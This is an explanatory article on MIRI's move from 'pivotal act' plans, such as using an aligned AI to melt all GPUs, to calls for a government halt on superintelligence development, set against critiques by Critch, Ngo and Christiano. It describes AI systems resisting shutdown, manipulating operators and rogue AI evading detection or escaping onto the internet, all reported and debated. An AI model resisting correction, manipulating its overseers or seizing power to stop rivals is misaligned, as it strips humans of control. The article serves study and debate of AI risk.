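# From a pivotal act by aligned AI to a government-enforced halt on superintelligence development

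## The problem both remedies were meant to solve

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the first artificial intelligence (AI) to far exceed human ability will kill everyone on Earth if its makers use anything like present methods. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. For years they hoped that one careful group would build a safe AI and use it to stop every other project. Since 2023 they have asked governments to stop the work worldwide, by force if necessary. Both remedies respond to the same problem: one group's success at making AI safe does not by itself restrain the others.

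### MIRI up to 2020

MIRI began with nearly the opposite aim. Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its first formal purpose, according to the wiki *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and MIRI now describes the original goal as speeding up progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky assumed at the time that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 he had decided this was wrong, and the institute turned to how to give such a machine goals acceptable to humans.

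Between 2006 and 2012 the institute mostly built an audience, through Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and the community blog LessWrong that grew out of them. It took its present name in 2013 and spent the next several years on the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should think and decide. In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its senior staff explained that they had come to think human-level AI was likely to arrive sooner than they had expected, partly because the field was attracting more money and talent.

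MIRI's new research push of 2017 sought a different foundation for AI, one that would let the builders see how the system thinks. Developers produce today's AI by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers a little at a time to improve its outputs. MIRI kept most of the new work private. Its budget was roughly $1.9 million in 2017, and by 2020 it was spending over $7.4 million a year, though some of that year's costs came from moving staff during the pandemic.

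In December 2020, Soares announced in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory was at fault. The reason was partly that the work was going too slowly for the time they believed they had, so the failure is weak evidence that nobody could build an AI on such foundations. It left the institute without a favored route to a safe system when its research leaders were also pessimistic about most of the routes other people proposed.

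### Terms and premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a human can. A superintelligence is an AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the term AGI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because people disagree so much about its meaning, as Kraus (2025) notes in a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

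Alignment means making an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend, and also names the research field that attempts this. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) sets a lower standard. He would accept a powerful AGI with a less than fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts the problem as solved if there are any survivors.

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. Engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, in a repetitive mathematical structure, and an optimization procedure adjusts them over months using trillions of words of text. A run's size is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations. AI chips are the processors that do this arithmetic, and most are descended from the graphics processing units (GPUs) used for video games. Each chip performs many simple multiplications at once, and the largest runs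 need many thousands of chips working together in a data center.

The proponents' case depends on several premises, each of which others in the field dispute. One is that superintelligence may follow AGI quickly. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that adding computing power to an AI can be as simple as connecting more chips. An AI able to do AI research could also help design its successor. The mathematician I. J. Good had already predicted an "intelligence explosion" of machines designing better machines in 1964, in a passage that jefftk (2026) quotes in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows the work down. Kraus, however, thinks a sharp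 jump past some threshold is far from certain, and that without one there might be time to correct mistakes.

The proponents also hold that present methods do not produce aligned systems. Nobody can determine a model's goals by inspecting its billions of weights, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that rewarding good behavior in training will leave a very capable system with strange aims that nobody chose. They compare this with evolution, which favored survival and reproduction but produced creatures that crave ice cream. Kraus answers that evolution had no engineers to pause it, run tests and make changes, and that AI systems may speed up alignment research. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers too little evidence for such a strong thesis.

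The remaining premise is that the first failure cannot be undone. Researchers learn from the errors of weak systems because everyone survives them. Once a system can kill everyone, an error in aligning it leaves nobody to try again, so the builders must succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, rejects the underlying assumption that defeat would be sudden. He argues that even a superintelligence would need a long time to move material around the world, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack without being detected. If he is right, people might notice a failure and contain it.

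### Why one safe AI is not enough

Even if one group gets past all this and builds an aligned superintelligence, the chips, published algorithms and trained engineers that made it possible will still be spread across the world. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so as well. The trend matters more to him than the exact figure. As hardware and algorithms improve, weaker and weaker actors with a smaller share of the world's computing power can build an AI that could destroy the world.

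His usual example of the rival was Facebook AI Research, part of the company now called Meta, whose leaders he accused of openly disdaining AI safety. He wrote that a careful group that kept to safe, limited uses of its AI would not prevent this laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The example is dated, but the same argument applies to any developer with enough chips and too little caution.

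Yudkowsky considered two easier solutions and rejected both. The leading developers could all agree to hold back, but that would only delay the point at which someone outside the agreement catches up, unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide. Or the careful group could build only an AI too weak to be dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that a sponge is also very safe, but building a sponge doesn't stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He thinks an AI weak enough to pose no threat would also lack the power to change what rivals are doing.

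The successful group could publish its methods, which would make other developers safer to the extent that the methods took little time or money and the others wanted to use them. But a developer that skips a slow safety procedure gains time on one that follows it, and that lead is valuable in a commercial or military rivalry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The newsletter writer Quoth the Raven (2026) reported in *We May Only Get One Chance To Stop AI* that Coxon thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere but said that competition makes restraint difficult without broader coordination.

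### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the problem easier to see. Let six developers be capable of building a superintelligence, and let each have a 2 percent chance per year of building one that kills everyone, independently of the others. The chance that all six avoid this for a year is 0.98 multiplied by itself six times, or about 0.89, which leaves a risk of 11 percent. In general, with *n* developers, a yearly chance *p* for each and *t* years, the total risk is

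1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

In the next case, the most careful developer solves alignment completely, which reduces its own chance to zero, but does nothing about the other five. The table gives the total risk for this case and some others.

| Case | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six developers at 2% each | 11% | 45% | 70% | 91% |
| One becomes safe, five remain at 2% | 10% | 40% | 64% | 87% |
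| The five halve their risk to 1% | 5% | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| Four of the five quit, one remains at 2% | 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| Five at 2%, all stopped after year 3 | 10% | 26% | 26% | 26% |

If the careful developer succeeds completely, the ten-year risk falls only from 70 to 64 percent. Halving everyone else's risk helps much more, but it mainly delays the danger, since the other five developers reach in twenty years the level of risk they would otherwise have reached in ten. The risk keeps rising even if only one reckless developer is left. It levels off only in the last row, where something stops all of them at once. The earlier the stop, the lower that level, and a stop after one year would have held the risk at 10 percent.

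A 2 percent annual risk from each of five developers adds up to about 10 percent a year for the world, which lies between two recent estimates quoted in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10 percent. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" for misaligned AI ending normal life within a single year, though his figure also covers enslavement and the collateral damage of major wars. Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than either, and once told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist's chance of being killed by AI was 99.5 percent.

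The model leaves out some factors that would raise the risk and others that would lower it. It holds the number of developers fixed, but Yudkowsky expects it to grow. If the number started at five and grew by two a year, the ten-year risk would rise from 64 to 94 percent.

It also treats the developers as independent, although they use similar methods and would tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that alignment is easy and nobody builds a lethal system, and a 50 percent chance that it is hard and each of the five developers has a 4 percent risk per year of building one. The average risk is still 2 percent per year, but the ten-year total falls from 64 to about 43 percent, and the total over any period can never exceed 50 percent.

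The most important assumption is probably that each developer's risk stays constant. If safety methods improved and spread so fast that the risk halved every year, the total risk for the five would never exceed about 18 percent, and nobody would have to stop anyone. Critics like Kraus hope for something close to this, with each generation of AI helping to make the next one safe. The severity of the several-developers problem therefore depends on the disputed premises, since the problem is much milder if alignment becomes easy and routine than if it stays hard.

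A stop may also be dangerous, especially if the means of stopping everyone is itself a powerful AI. Suppose a stop comes after three years and has a chance *q* of killing everyone. On the table's numbers, it still gives better odds of surviving the first ten years than letting the five developers continue, as long as *q* is below about one half. Yudkowsky does not derive his tolerance for a nearly fifty percent chance of disaster this way, but the arithmetic shows how someone with his expectations could find such a gamble reasonable. If the yearly risk per developer were 0.1 percent instead of 2 percent, *q* would have to be below about 3 percent. People who disagree about the premises will therefore disagree about how dangerous a remedy they can accept.

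### Two ways to stop everyone

MIRI's earlier answer was to use one AI to stop the others. The *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) used the term "acute risk period" for the time when AGI threatens a catastrophe and forces decisions under pressure. MIRI thought the most likely way out was for a trustworthy project with a technological lead to build the most limited aligned AGI that would suffice, and have it automate a small set of science and engineering tasks that would end the danger. Yudkowsky calls such a decisive step a pivotal act. MIRI later explained in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that this was its picture of how the world might get through this period, and that it was not trying to develop AGI itself.

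The newer answer gives the task to governments. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. MIRI held the same position by the end of the next year, writing that without an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research, an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" (MIRI, 2024).

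## The pivotal act: using one aligned AI to stop all other projects

Yudkowsky named the pivotal act in a 2015 article for Arbital, an online encyclopedia that held much of his technical writing on alignment. *Pivotal act* reserves the term for actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". This excludes most good deeds. A cure for cancer would save millions of lives, but would make no difference in a billion years if an unaligned superintelligence killed everyone shortly afterwards.

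"Pivotal event" originally included disasters, such as a superintelligence killing everyone, but researchers kept needing a term for only the good cases. One contributor pointed out that destroying the world is much easier than saving it, so the difficulty of a pivotal event depends heavily on whether destruction counts. With Yudkowsky's agreement, this contributor revised the article on 16 November 2021. Since then, "pivotal act" has meant a good action that decisively secures a win or makes one much more likely.

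### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky called the definition "guarded" because he expected people to stretch it. He imagined a funder who fears human extinction and offers grants for AI safety. An applicant who would find it easier to write a paper about driverless trucks could argue that the trucks will cause unemployment, which will slow economic growth, make countries more hostile to each other and so make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if all of that is true, the paper would be one of a great many influences on relations between countries, and Yudkowsky wanted to exclude anything whose benefit depends on adding one influence to so many others.

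He illustrated the distinction with a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for lethal, and the other cards are lesser AI products. The dealer turns over cards until an ace appears or some card stops the game. If 10 percent of the aces are red, the first ace has a 10 percent chance of being red, no matter how slowly the dealer works or how many other cards come first. A card that slows the dealing by 1 percent is therefore not pivotal, while one that raises the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent is. A joker that kept every ace out of the game forever would matter just as much, but it wouldn't necessarily be good, because it would also rule out the red aces.

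Yudkowsky considered a card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent, and judged it highly desirable but not pivotal. He did not specify how large an increase, between one and eighty percentage points, would count as pivotal. Forty such cards would do as much as one very good card, if someone could find forty and their effects added up.

People disagree about whether small improvements add up. In the discussion following *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a critic argued that the term imposes an artificial break on a continuous range of actions and pushes people to look for heroic ones. The critic compared AI to nuclear power plants, which are safe because engineers intervene at many points and add layers of defense, although firefighters may occasionally save one. The critic also expected developers to want some alignment for commercial reasons, because aligned systems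 perform better, but did not claim that this would be enough. Rob Bensinger, one of Yudkowsky's colleagues at MIRI, replied that people can't use a general rule about complex systems to recognize when a situation is an exception, and that AGI has no close precedent. The disagreement is hard to settle in the abstract, but the nuclear industry could learn from its accidents, so the comparison supports the critic only if early AI failures are also survivable.

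The same post complains that people use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. In the card game a delay is worthless because the colors of the aces never change, but in reality researchers could use the time to make a good outcome more likely. One reply therefore conceded that a six-year delay would be pivotal if someone had a second plan that would succeed in that time. Without such a plan, the effect of the act must last until the researchers finish their work.

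Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts includes making some humans much smarter than anyone now alive, and building a limited AI that can prevent hostile superintelligences from arising. A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is only a borderline case, although it is closer to MIRI's current proposal than anything on the main list. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, doesn't count because a proof wouldn't help solve the alignment problem.

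### The plan in order

Yudkowsky described the timing in a September 2021 written conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which Soares moderated. He thought that, in the best case, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few groups had AGI and could still choose not to make it powerful enough to destroy the world. Somebody would have to use that period to prevent anyone else from building AI that powerful later.

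In this plan, a group builds an AI that is only as powerful as one demanding task requires, and aligns it for that task alone. The AI doesn't need to share human values in general, but it must do the task without killing everyone. It then disables the rival projects or gives its operators the means to do so. With nobody else able to build a superintelligence, researchers have time to work on the full alignment problem, including what an AI should want if it can act without restrictions. Eventually the operators must lift the restriction on building superintelligence, or humanity would lose most of what an aligned one could offer.

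A pivotal act requires restraint from the leading group as well as skill. The group has to stop making its AI more powerful before its alignment methods would fail, even while its rivals are catching up.

### Why a limited task seemed easier

In Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky approaches this problem by starting from two designs that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had distinguished. A genie, or task AI, follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort. A sovereign pursues long-term goals on its own. It might, for example, work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and then bring that about.

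The task AI has several advantages over a sovereign. Its operators can limit its abilities to what the task needs, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as much as it could. If the task AI notices that an order is ambiguous, it can ask them what they meant. They also have less to specify, since explaining to an AI how to cure cancer without killing the patients is difficult, but probably less difficult than explaining everything that people value. The article describes this as an improvement from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

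Even a small task is hard to specify safely. Suppose an AI receives a score of 1 if a certain car is pink and 0 if it isn't, and tries to maximize its expected score. That expected score equals the probability that the car is pink, which never quite reaches 1. The AI could always raise it a little by applying another coat, checking its cameras or guarding the car against anyone who might repaint it. The designers need an AI that treats the job as finished and stops. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) collected problems of this kind, such as how to have an AI paint all cars pink without filling the reachable universe with pink cars. Yudkowsky noted that MIRI and related organizations had recently become more interested in sponsoring work on them.

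The researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the limits would add much safety, though he accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that powerful AI has a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity. In the comments on the Arbital article, he argued that an AI that has to get every goal from a human would be at a great disadvantage. If people need advice from other AIs to choose the goals, and those AIs also need human instructions, the demands on human time multiply.

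Christiano proposed modifying a task AI that is safe under supervision so that it consults its operator only occasionally, and otherwise predicts what the operator would say and acts on the prediction. The modified AI could fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if the original would have failed too. He thought wrong predictions would mostly do little harm, since even a crude model of a person would correctly predict that the person won't order their own death.

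Yudkowsky replied that it is much easier to have an AI make a burrito with few side effects than to have it predict what people would think about the long-run effects of burrito-making AIs on society. He also thought Christiano was assuming a solution to the hardest part, which is building a system that does useful things and kills people only if it makes a factual mistake. He thought it more likely than not that a sovereign would be much harder to build than a task AI. But he acknowledged that nearly all of the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, in which case limiting the task would make the problem hardly any easier.

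By June 2022 Yudkowsky was pessimistic about both designs. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that a sovereign was far out of reach for a first attempt, and that an AI which accepts human correction looked less hopeless but "still lethally unworkable". An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent mathematical description of an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. Many people first heard of pivotal acts in late 2021, when MIRI published the conversation with Ngo and others like it. Yudkowsky already thought then that alignment methods were nowhere near good enough for the plan.

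Others still defend the easier target. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* argues that an AI that wants only to follow instructions can help its operators keep it aligned as it becomes smarter. The builders might then have to get fewer things right in advance, but the AI would already have to follow instructions well enough to be an honest collaborator.

### Fifty fast researchers, and melted chips

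One of the two standard examples comes from the 2015 article. The builders create an AI that understands matter very well but models human minds only crudely, so that it is worse at manipulating people. They ask it for a device that can scan human brains and run them as accurate computer simulations. They then scan fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed.

At that speed, each copy experiences about 27 years per calendar day. If the nearest rival were six months behind, each copy would have about 5,000 years to work on alignment, or 250,000 researcher-years among them. They might still fail, and the scan would not by itself stop any rival. Arbital counts the scan as pivotal because it turns a hurried race between equals into one where a single team has practically unlimited time to check its work. The example depends heavily on lack of time being the main obstacle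 to alignment research. Thousands of years of thinking would help less if the researchers needed experiments on real machines that run at normal speed.

The other example is "melt all GPUs". Yudkowsky described it to Ngo as building tiny self-replicating machines that spread through the open air and do nothing except melt the world's GPUs. He said openly that it was a stand-in. Every act he considered powerful enough lay outside the Overton window, the range of proposals people consider politically acceptable. When someone objected to this one, he could truthfully answer that he didn't plan to do it. The machines would have to operate safely among the complications of the Earth's surface, which would take far more alignment work than necessary. He had an easier act in mind but didn't name it.

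In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky called his example of burning all GPUs "a mild overestimate" of the power required. The example shows the scale of what he meant, but outsiders can't judge from it whether the act he actually has in mind is feasible or acceptable. A reader asked him how other people were supposed to make progress on an idea he would not state in public.

Destroying the chips once would not be enough, because manufacturers would make more. In an invented example, a lethal training run needs one million chips and factories produce two million a year, so melting every existing chip delays the run by six months. Destroying the factories too might extend the delay to ten years. But if better algorithms halved the number of chips required each year, by the end of that decade a run would need only about a thousand, which someone could have hidden. Algorithmic research would probably slow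 down without chips to test ideas on, so the example exaggerates the problem, but the slowdown wouldn't remove it.

The machines would therefore have to keep working until people found a better arrangement. One commenter said the act would count as pivotal if it also prevented anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU, which would suspend AGI development until somebody chose to resume it. Another doubted that even this would hold, because ordinary processors can do much of the same work and chip designers could study how the machines detect GPUs and design one they would miss. Someone replied that whoever had such machines could take further action. That is probably right, but then the plan is no longer a single act. A system would have to police the world's computers continuously, perhaps for decades, and resist everyone who wants to stop it while still obeying its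 operators.

### Why no weak AI would do

A safer plan would use an AI too weak to be dangerous. People often proposed such weak pivotal acts, but in *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky argued that none exists. He reached this conclusion even though he would have accepted the considerable chance of mass death described in the previous section, and did not require proof of alignment or an exact match with human values. He thought a group able to get the risk that low could probably reduce it to under 5 percent with slightly more effort.

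1. Soon after the first group can build a lethal AI, several others will be able to, so the act has to stop all of them.
2. People cannot do this by themselves. If they could, they would have no need to wait for AI.
3. The AI must therefore find or do something that is beyond human ability.
4. People cannot fully check a plan that relies on knowledge they lack, and the abilities that make the plan work are also useful for harming them.
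5. An AI strong enough for the act is therefore strong enough to kill everyone if its alignment fails.

Yudkowsky compared such an AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only as long as its designers have got certain properties right. In this argument, a weak pivotal act exists only if a pivotal act requires less ability than the level at which an unaligned AI becomes lethal.

In the 2021 conversation, he suspected that the act required an AI noticeably better than humans at designing molecular machines. He thought that an AI with the general intelligence of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, and he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. If both guesses are right, *P* is well above *D*.

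But *P* also depends on how many people resist. If every major government wanted to close the large data centers, inspectors and police could handle most of the enforcement, and the AI might have nothing to do. Yudkowsky's claim that people can't stop AI development by themselves is therefore partly a claim about politics. A reader of the conversation suggested launching a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor factory, which requires no AI. Others replied that the factories would be back within a generation and the situation would be no better. The reader answered that for someone who expects to die within six months to two years, another ten years would multiply the remaining time by five to twenty. The proposal is monstrous and would probably fail even as a delay, but it shows that a lack of ideas isn't always what keeps people from stopping AI development themselves.

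Ngo proposed two milder pivotal acts. AI might help monitor all AGI projects well enough for the United States and China to work on a joint project without fearing a secret race. Or it might produce demonstrations of the danger that convinced the world's key decision-makers to hold back progress. Yudkowsky answered that adequate monitoring was not politically feasible, and that feasible monitoring would fail once the knowledge spread. He added that the AI would contribute little, so people could already try such monitoring, though he asked them not to because it would backfire. He objected to the demonstrations because he equated sufficiently compelling arguments with superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst ability to give an AI that one is trying to align.

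Yudkowsky's second answer seems too quick. A demonstration can persuade people because it is true and they can repeat it, and an AI could help produce one without understanding the audience especially well. His answer about monitoring depends on a political judgment, and within two years he was asking governments to track chips and shut down large training runs. The argument against weak acts could therefore become less convincing without any advance in AI, though this doesn't show that the judgment was wrong in 2021.

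The argument also leaves out AI that supplies labor instead of new ideas. People might know what to do but lack the hours to do it, as with examining millions of shipping records for smuggled chips. Yudkowsky's standard response to such proposals was to ask how the result would stop every rival. He told Ngo that if a rock were enough to save the world, he could easily supply a safe one. The challenge is fair, because inspecting records stops a rival only if some authority acts on the findings. So such an AI could at most make a human effort cheaper or more reliable.

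Yudkowsky accepted an important exception to the claim that people can't check the AI's work. Some answers are very hard to find but easy to verify. He told Ngo that if a machine-checkable proof of one theorem could save the world, he would immediately switch to building an AI that could produce it. He thought such an AI could plausibly be superhuman at proofs without having goals in the wider world. But no one has identified a theorem whose proof would stop other developers.

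Ngo hoped to extend the exception from mathematics to science, and alignment research in particular. Yudkowsky saw a large gap between mathematics and science, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and often plan experiments, which means choosing actions for their consequences. He compared the problem to building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Both take the same skill, so training an AI to drive one also teaches it to drive the other.

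Ngo replied that an AI might have only a little of the dangerous skill. It might reason brilliantly for a few hours but lose track of its aims over a month, or spend 99 percent of its effort on the scientific problem and 1 percent on manipulating the people carrying out its plan. Yudkowsky called that 1 percent lethal in a system that can design molecular machines, unless it was too little to complete a single thought about killing the operators.

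*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a later statement of Ngo's position, starts from the observation that AIs had solved several of the field's grand challenges, including chess, with far less general intelligence than people had expected. This is good evidence that *D* can be high for some abilities, but weaker evidence about *P*, because none of those successes gave anyone the power to stop a competitor. If alignment research turned out to be another such challenge, however, a fairly narrow AI might contribute a great deal to it before anyone built a lethal AI.

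Even then, its builders would have to stop in time. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* identifies an important difference between the two men over how hard it is to stop at an AI that can do research on its own but is not yet much more capable than humans. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expected less than five years between roughly human-level AGI and AI that destroys the world when someone increases its power. A longer interval would help Ngo's plan, since more of the research could come from systems that are still too weak to kill everyone.

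The case against weak pivotal acts is therefore strongest for an AI that has to defeat every rival against the will of governments, because in that case the power to stop everyone is very close to the power to kill everyone. The case is much weaker for an AI that assists people who already have the authority to act. Yudkowsky's main evidence that no weak pivotal act exists is that people had searched for one and failed. That puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes one, but it doesn't show that the search is hopeless.

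### What Yudkowsky conceded about the politics

After MIRI published the conversation, a reader asked Yudkowsky whether he expected a major government to back the team that melted the GPUs. The reader thought that without such backing, the nearest authority would arrest the team, seize the AI and force its operators to use it for other purposes.

Yudkowsky replied that he did not see how anyone could realistically get into a position to carry out such an act, "even assuming away the alignment problem". He couldn't picture the owners of the large AI companies, or the governments of the countries where they operate, knowingly going along with one. His best suggestion was that Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, might form an isolated team or make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. He said the political problem looked "a lot less impossible" than alignment,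 but that he did not know how to solve it.

The reader still worried that a small country that had just destroyed a vast amount of other people's property would be under enormous pressure, and that any of several larger powers would be tempted to take the AI for itself. Someone replied that Singapore would be harder to threaten if its ally could find and melt any object it chose. Yudkowsky had similarly observed that machines able to find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things with little extra difficulty, or at least be used as a threat.

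That solves the team's security problem by giving the team power over every army in the world. Arbital had already named this kind of temptation as the main disadvantage of a task AI. Its users are tempted for as long as it takes orders, whereas a sovereign's builders are tempted mostly during development. Andrew Critch and others consider the intention to acquire such power dangerous even if no one succeeds.

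Yudkowsky accepted that the difficulty of a pivotal act includes everything its operators must do before and after it to keep the situation stable. The same reader worried that even if somebody unexpectedly solved alignment, the plan might still fail because nobody had been working on the politics. Yudkowsky and Ngo had not tried to work out the politics in their conversation. Ngo said he was unsure how the geopolitics would work and less qualified to discuss it than the nature of intelligence. He also objected that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". Yudkowsky offered to discuss the objection, but they agreed to keep to one subject and returned to how minds work.

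## Objections to planning a pivotal act, and the replies

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get into a position to carry out a pivotal act. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch thinks people should not even plan one, because the plan would do harm long before anyone had an AI that could carry it out.

### The harm done by the plan itself

Critch made this case in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), which is about plans to use a safe AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. He defined force broadly to include hacking into competitors' computers to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, running automated media campaigns to get them shut down by law, and threatening them with any of these.

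Critch's argument begins with hiring. The group needs people who will at least tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. It will find it hard to cooperate in good faith with other institutions, which will start to avoid it. As the group grows, its members will know each other less well, and a newcomer who questions the plan will look like a possible traitor. If the team does obtain a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can stop the team or defend themselves. Critch later added that the head of such a company would have reason to worry too, because an employee willing to violate other companies' property for the greater good might leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the employer.

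The plan also affects people outside the group. Staff change jobs, so rivals will find out about it. They will then fear that an attack on their hardware could go wrong and injure them, and they will want to reach AGI first. Both motives lead them to take more risks.

Critch had heard dozens of people argue that since one safe AGI would not keep other projects from building a lethal one, the first group to build AGI should use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. He accepted the premise but denied that the conclusion follows, because the developer doesn't have to do everything alone. Well before it has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation. Critch agreed that humanity should have ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping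 onto the internet, but he objected to AGI developers planning and building them.

A commenter answered that people who favor pivotal acts aren't making a logical mistake. They imagine a world like the present one, in which most organizations aren't worried about AGI, and telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to do it. The commenter agreed with Critch about the downsides of advocating aggressive action. This reply seems right about the logic. The two sides mostly disagree about how likely outsiders are to act on the evidence.

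They also disagree about how much there is to lose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world faces a 60 percent risk of catastrophe, and that a laboratory has a 10 percent chance of ever being able to carry out the act, which would cut the risk to 20 percent. The plan then lowers the overall risk by 4 percentage points, a tenth of 40. But rivals become frightened as soon as they hear of the plan, whether or not the act ever happens. If their fear adds 5 points to the risk, the plan does more harm than good.

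Now suppose the risk starts at 99 percent and the act would cut it to 50. With a one-in-ten chance of success, the plan would lower the risk by almost 5 points on average, while frightened rivals can add at most 1, because the risk can't exceed 100 percent. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky could therefore accept nearly everything Critch says about fear and still want the plan. Critch's objection still partly applies, since a faster race would leave the careful laboratory less time to align its AI and so reduce its chance of success.

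Rivals may also fear a laboratory that has no such plan. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that the first groups to control an AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before AGIs capable of improving themselves become widespread. If governments and other developers reason the same way, they will distrust whoever is in the lead, and even a sincere promise not to attempt the act would reassure them less than Critch hopes. Such a promise would still be better than announcing the attempt, which would confirm their suspicion.

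### The pivotal process

Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agreed that humanity needs a large change of direction, but he wanted it to come from many people and institutions, each doing part of the work. He called this a pivotal process. It might achieve the same outcome as a pivotal act without any single person, company or AI bringing it about.

Critch's example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet is much more secure and a network of devices can emit electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if some companies designed the emitters, others built them, and various states installed them in their own territory. He asked readers to assume that the immune system would be enough to make the world safe, because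 he was interested in how people might bring it about.

He thought the process would be safer because it could change the world piecemeal. He also thought it would be easier, since nobody would constantly be alarming others or trying to staff a laboratory with people who think like villains. He agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, but took this as a reason not to give the task to a single agent. He did not predict that humanity would solve the coordination problems involved.

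Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded less frightening than burning all GPUs only because Critch had left it vague. He asked how much more secure the internet would be, whether that meant superhuman AIs rewriting its software, who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence would be used against countries that refused. He also asked whether AI drones would kill the political leaders who opposed the plan, in order to spare civilians, and who would control the drones. He had chosen his own example to be frank about how frightening such plans are. He said nobody could tell whether Critch had a less frightening plan until Critch described it more precisely.

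Other readers found technical problems. One thought that the emitters would need explosive charges, which would make the network resemble missiles that launch themselves. A false alarm would then cause an attack. A network in the United States would have to fire into China or Russia if the suspected AI was there. Another pointed out that people couldn't do so much monitoring by hand. It would take complicated, constantly updated software, which a superhuman hacker could probably break into. A rogue AI might only need to suppress the alarm until it had moved to equipment that the pulses couldn't reach.

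Yudkowsky is right that the example involves coercion. Some countries would refuse the emitters, and if the network stopped at their borders, everyone would be exposed to an AI built there. But he did not show that coercion by many institutions is as dangerous as coercion by one. If a dozen governments each control part of the network, none of them can easily turn it on the others, and each can switch off its own part if the detectors prove unreliable. A team with the only aligned superintelligence has no such restraints. His complaint about vagueness also applies to him, since he never named the easier act he had in mind.

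A defender of pivotal acts also argued that every extra participant slows a project down. Careful projects are already likely to be slower than careless ones, and if a lethal AGI will appear within a few years of the first safe one, adding a committee could make the careful project lose. The defender distinguished between an action that is unlikely to cause a disaster and one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. For example, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the American drug regulator blocked tests for the virus, which prevented some harm from bad tests but led to much greater harm from the lack of testing.

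The distinction is useful, but it supports a pivotal act only if the leading project is careful and its AI is aligned. If the project's leaders are mistaken about either, an outsider who delays them may be the last person able to save everyone. The harm from delay also depends heavily on how early the process begins, because states that have installed most of a monitoring system before anyone builds AGI don't have to negotiate it in the few months afterwards.

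### Ruling the world in order to stop AI

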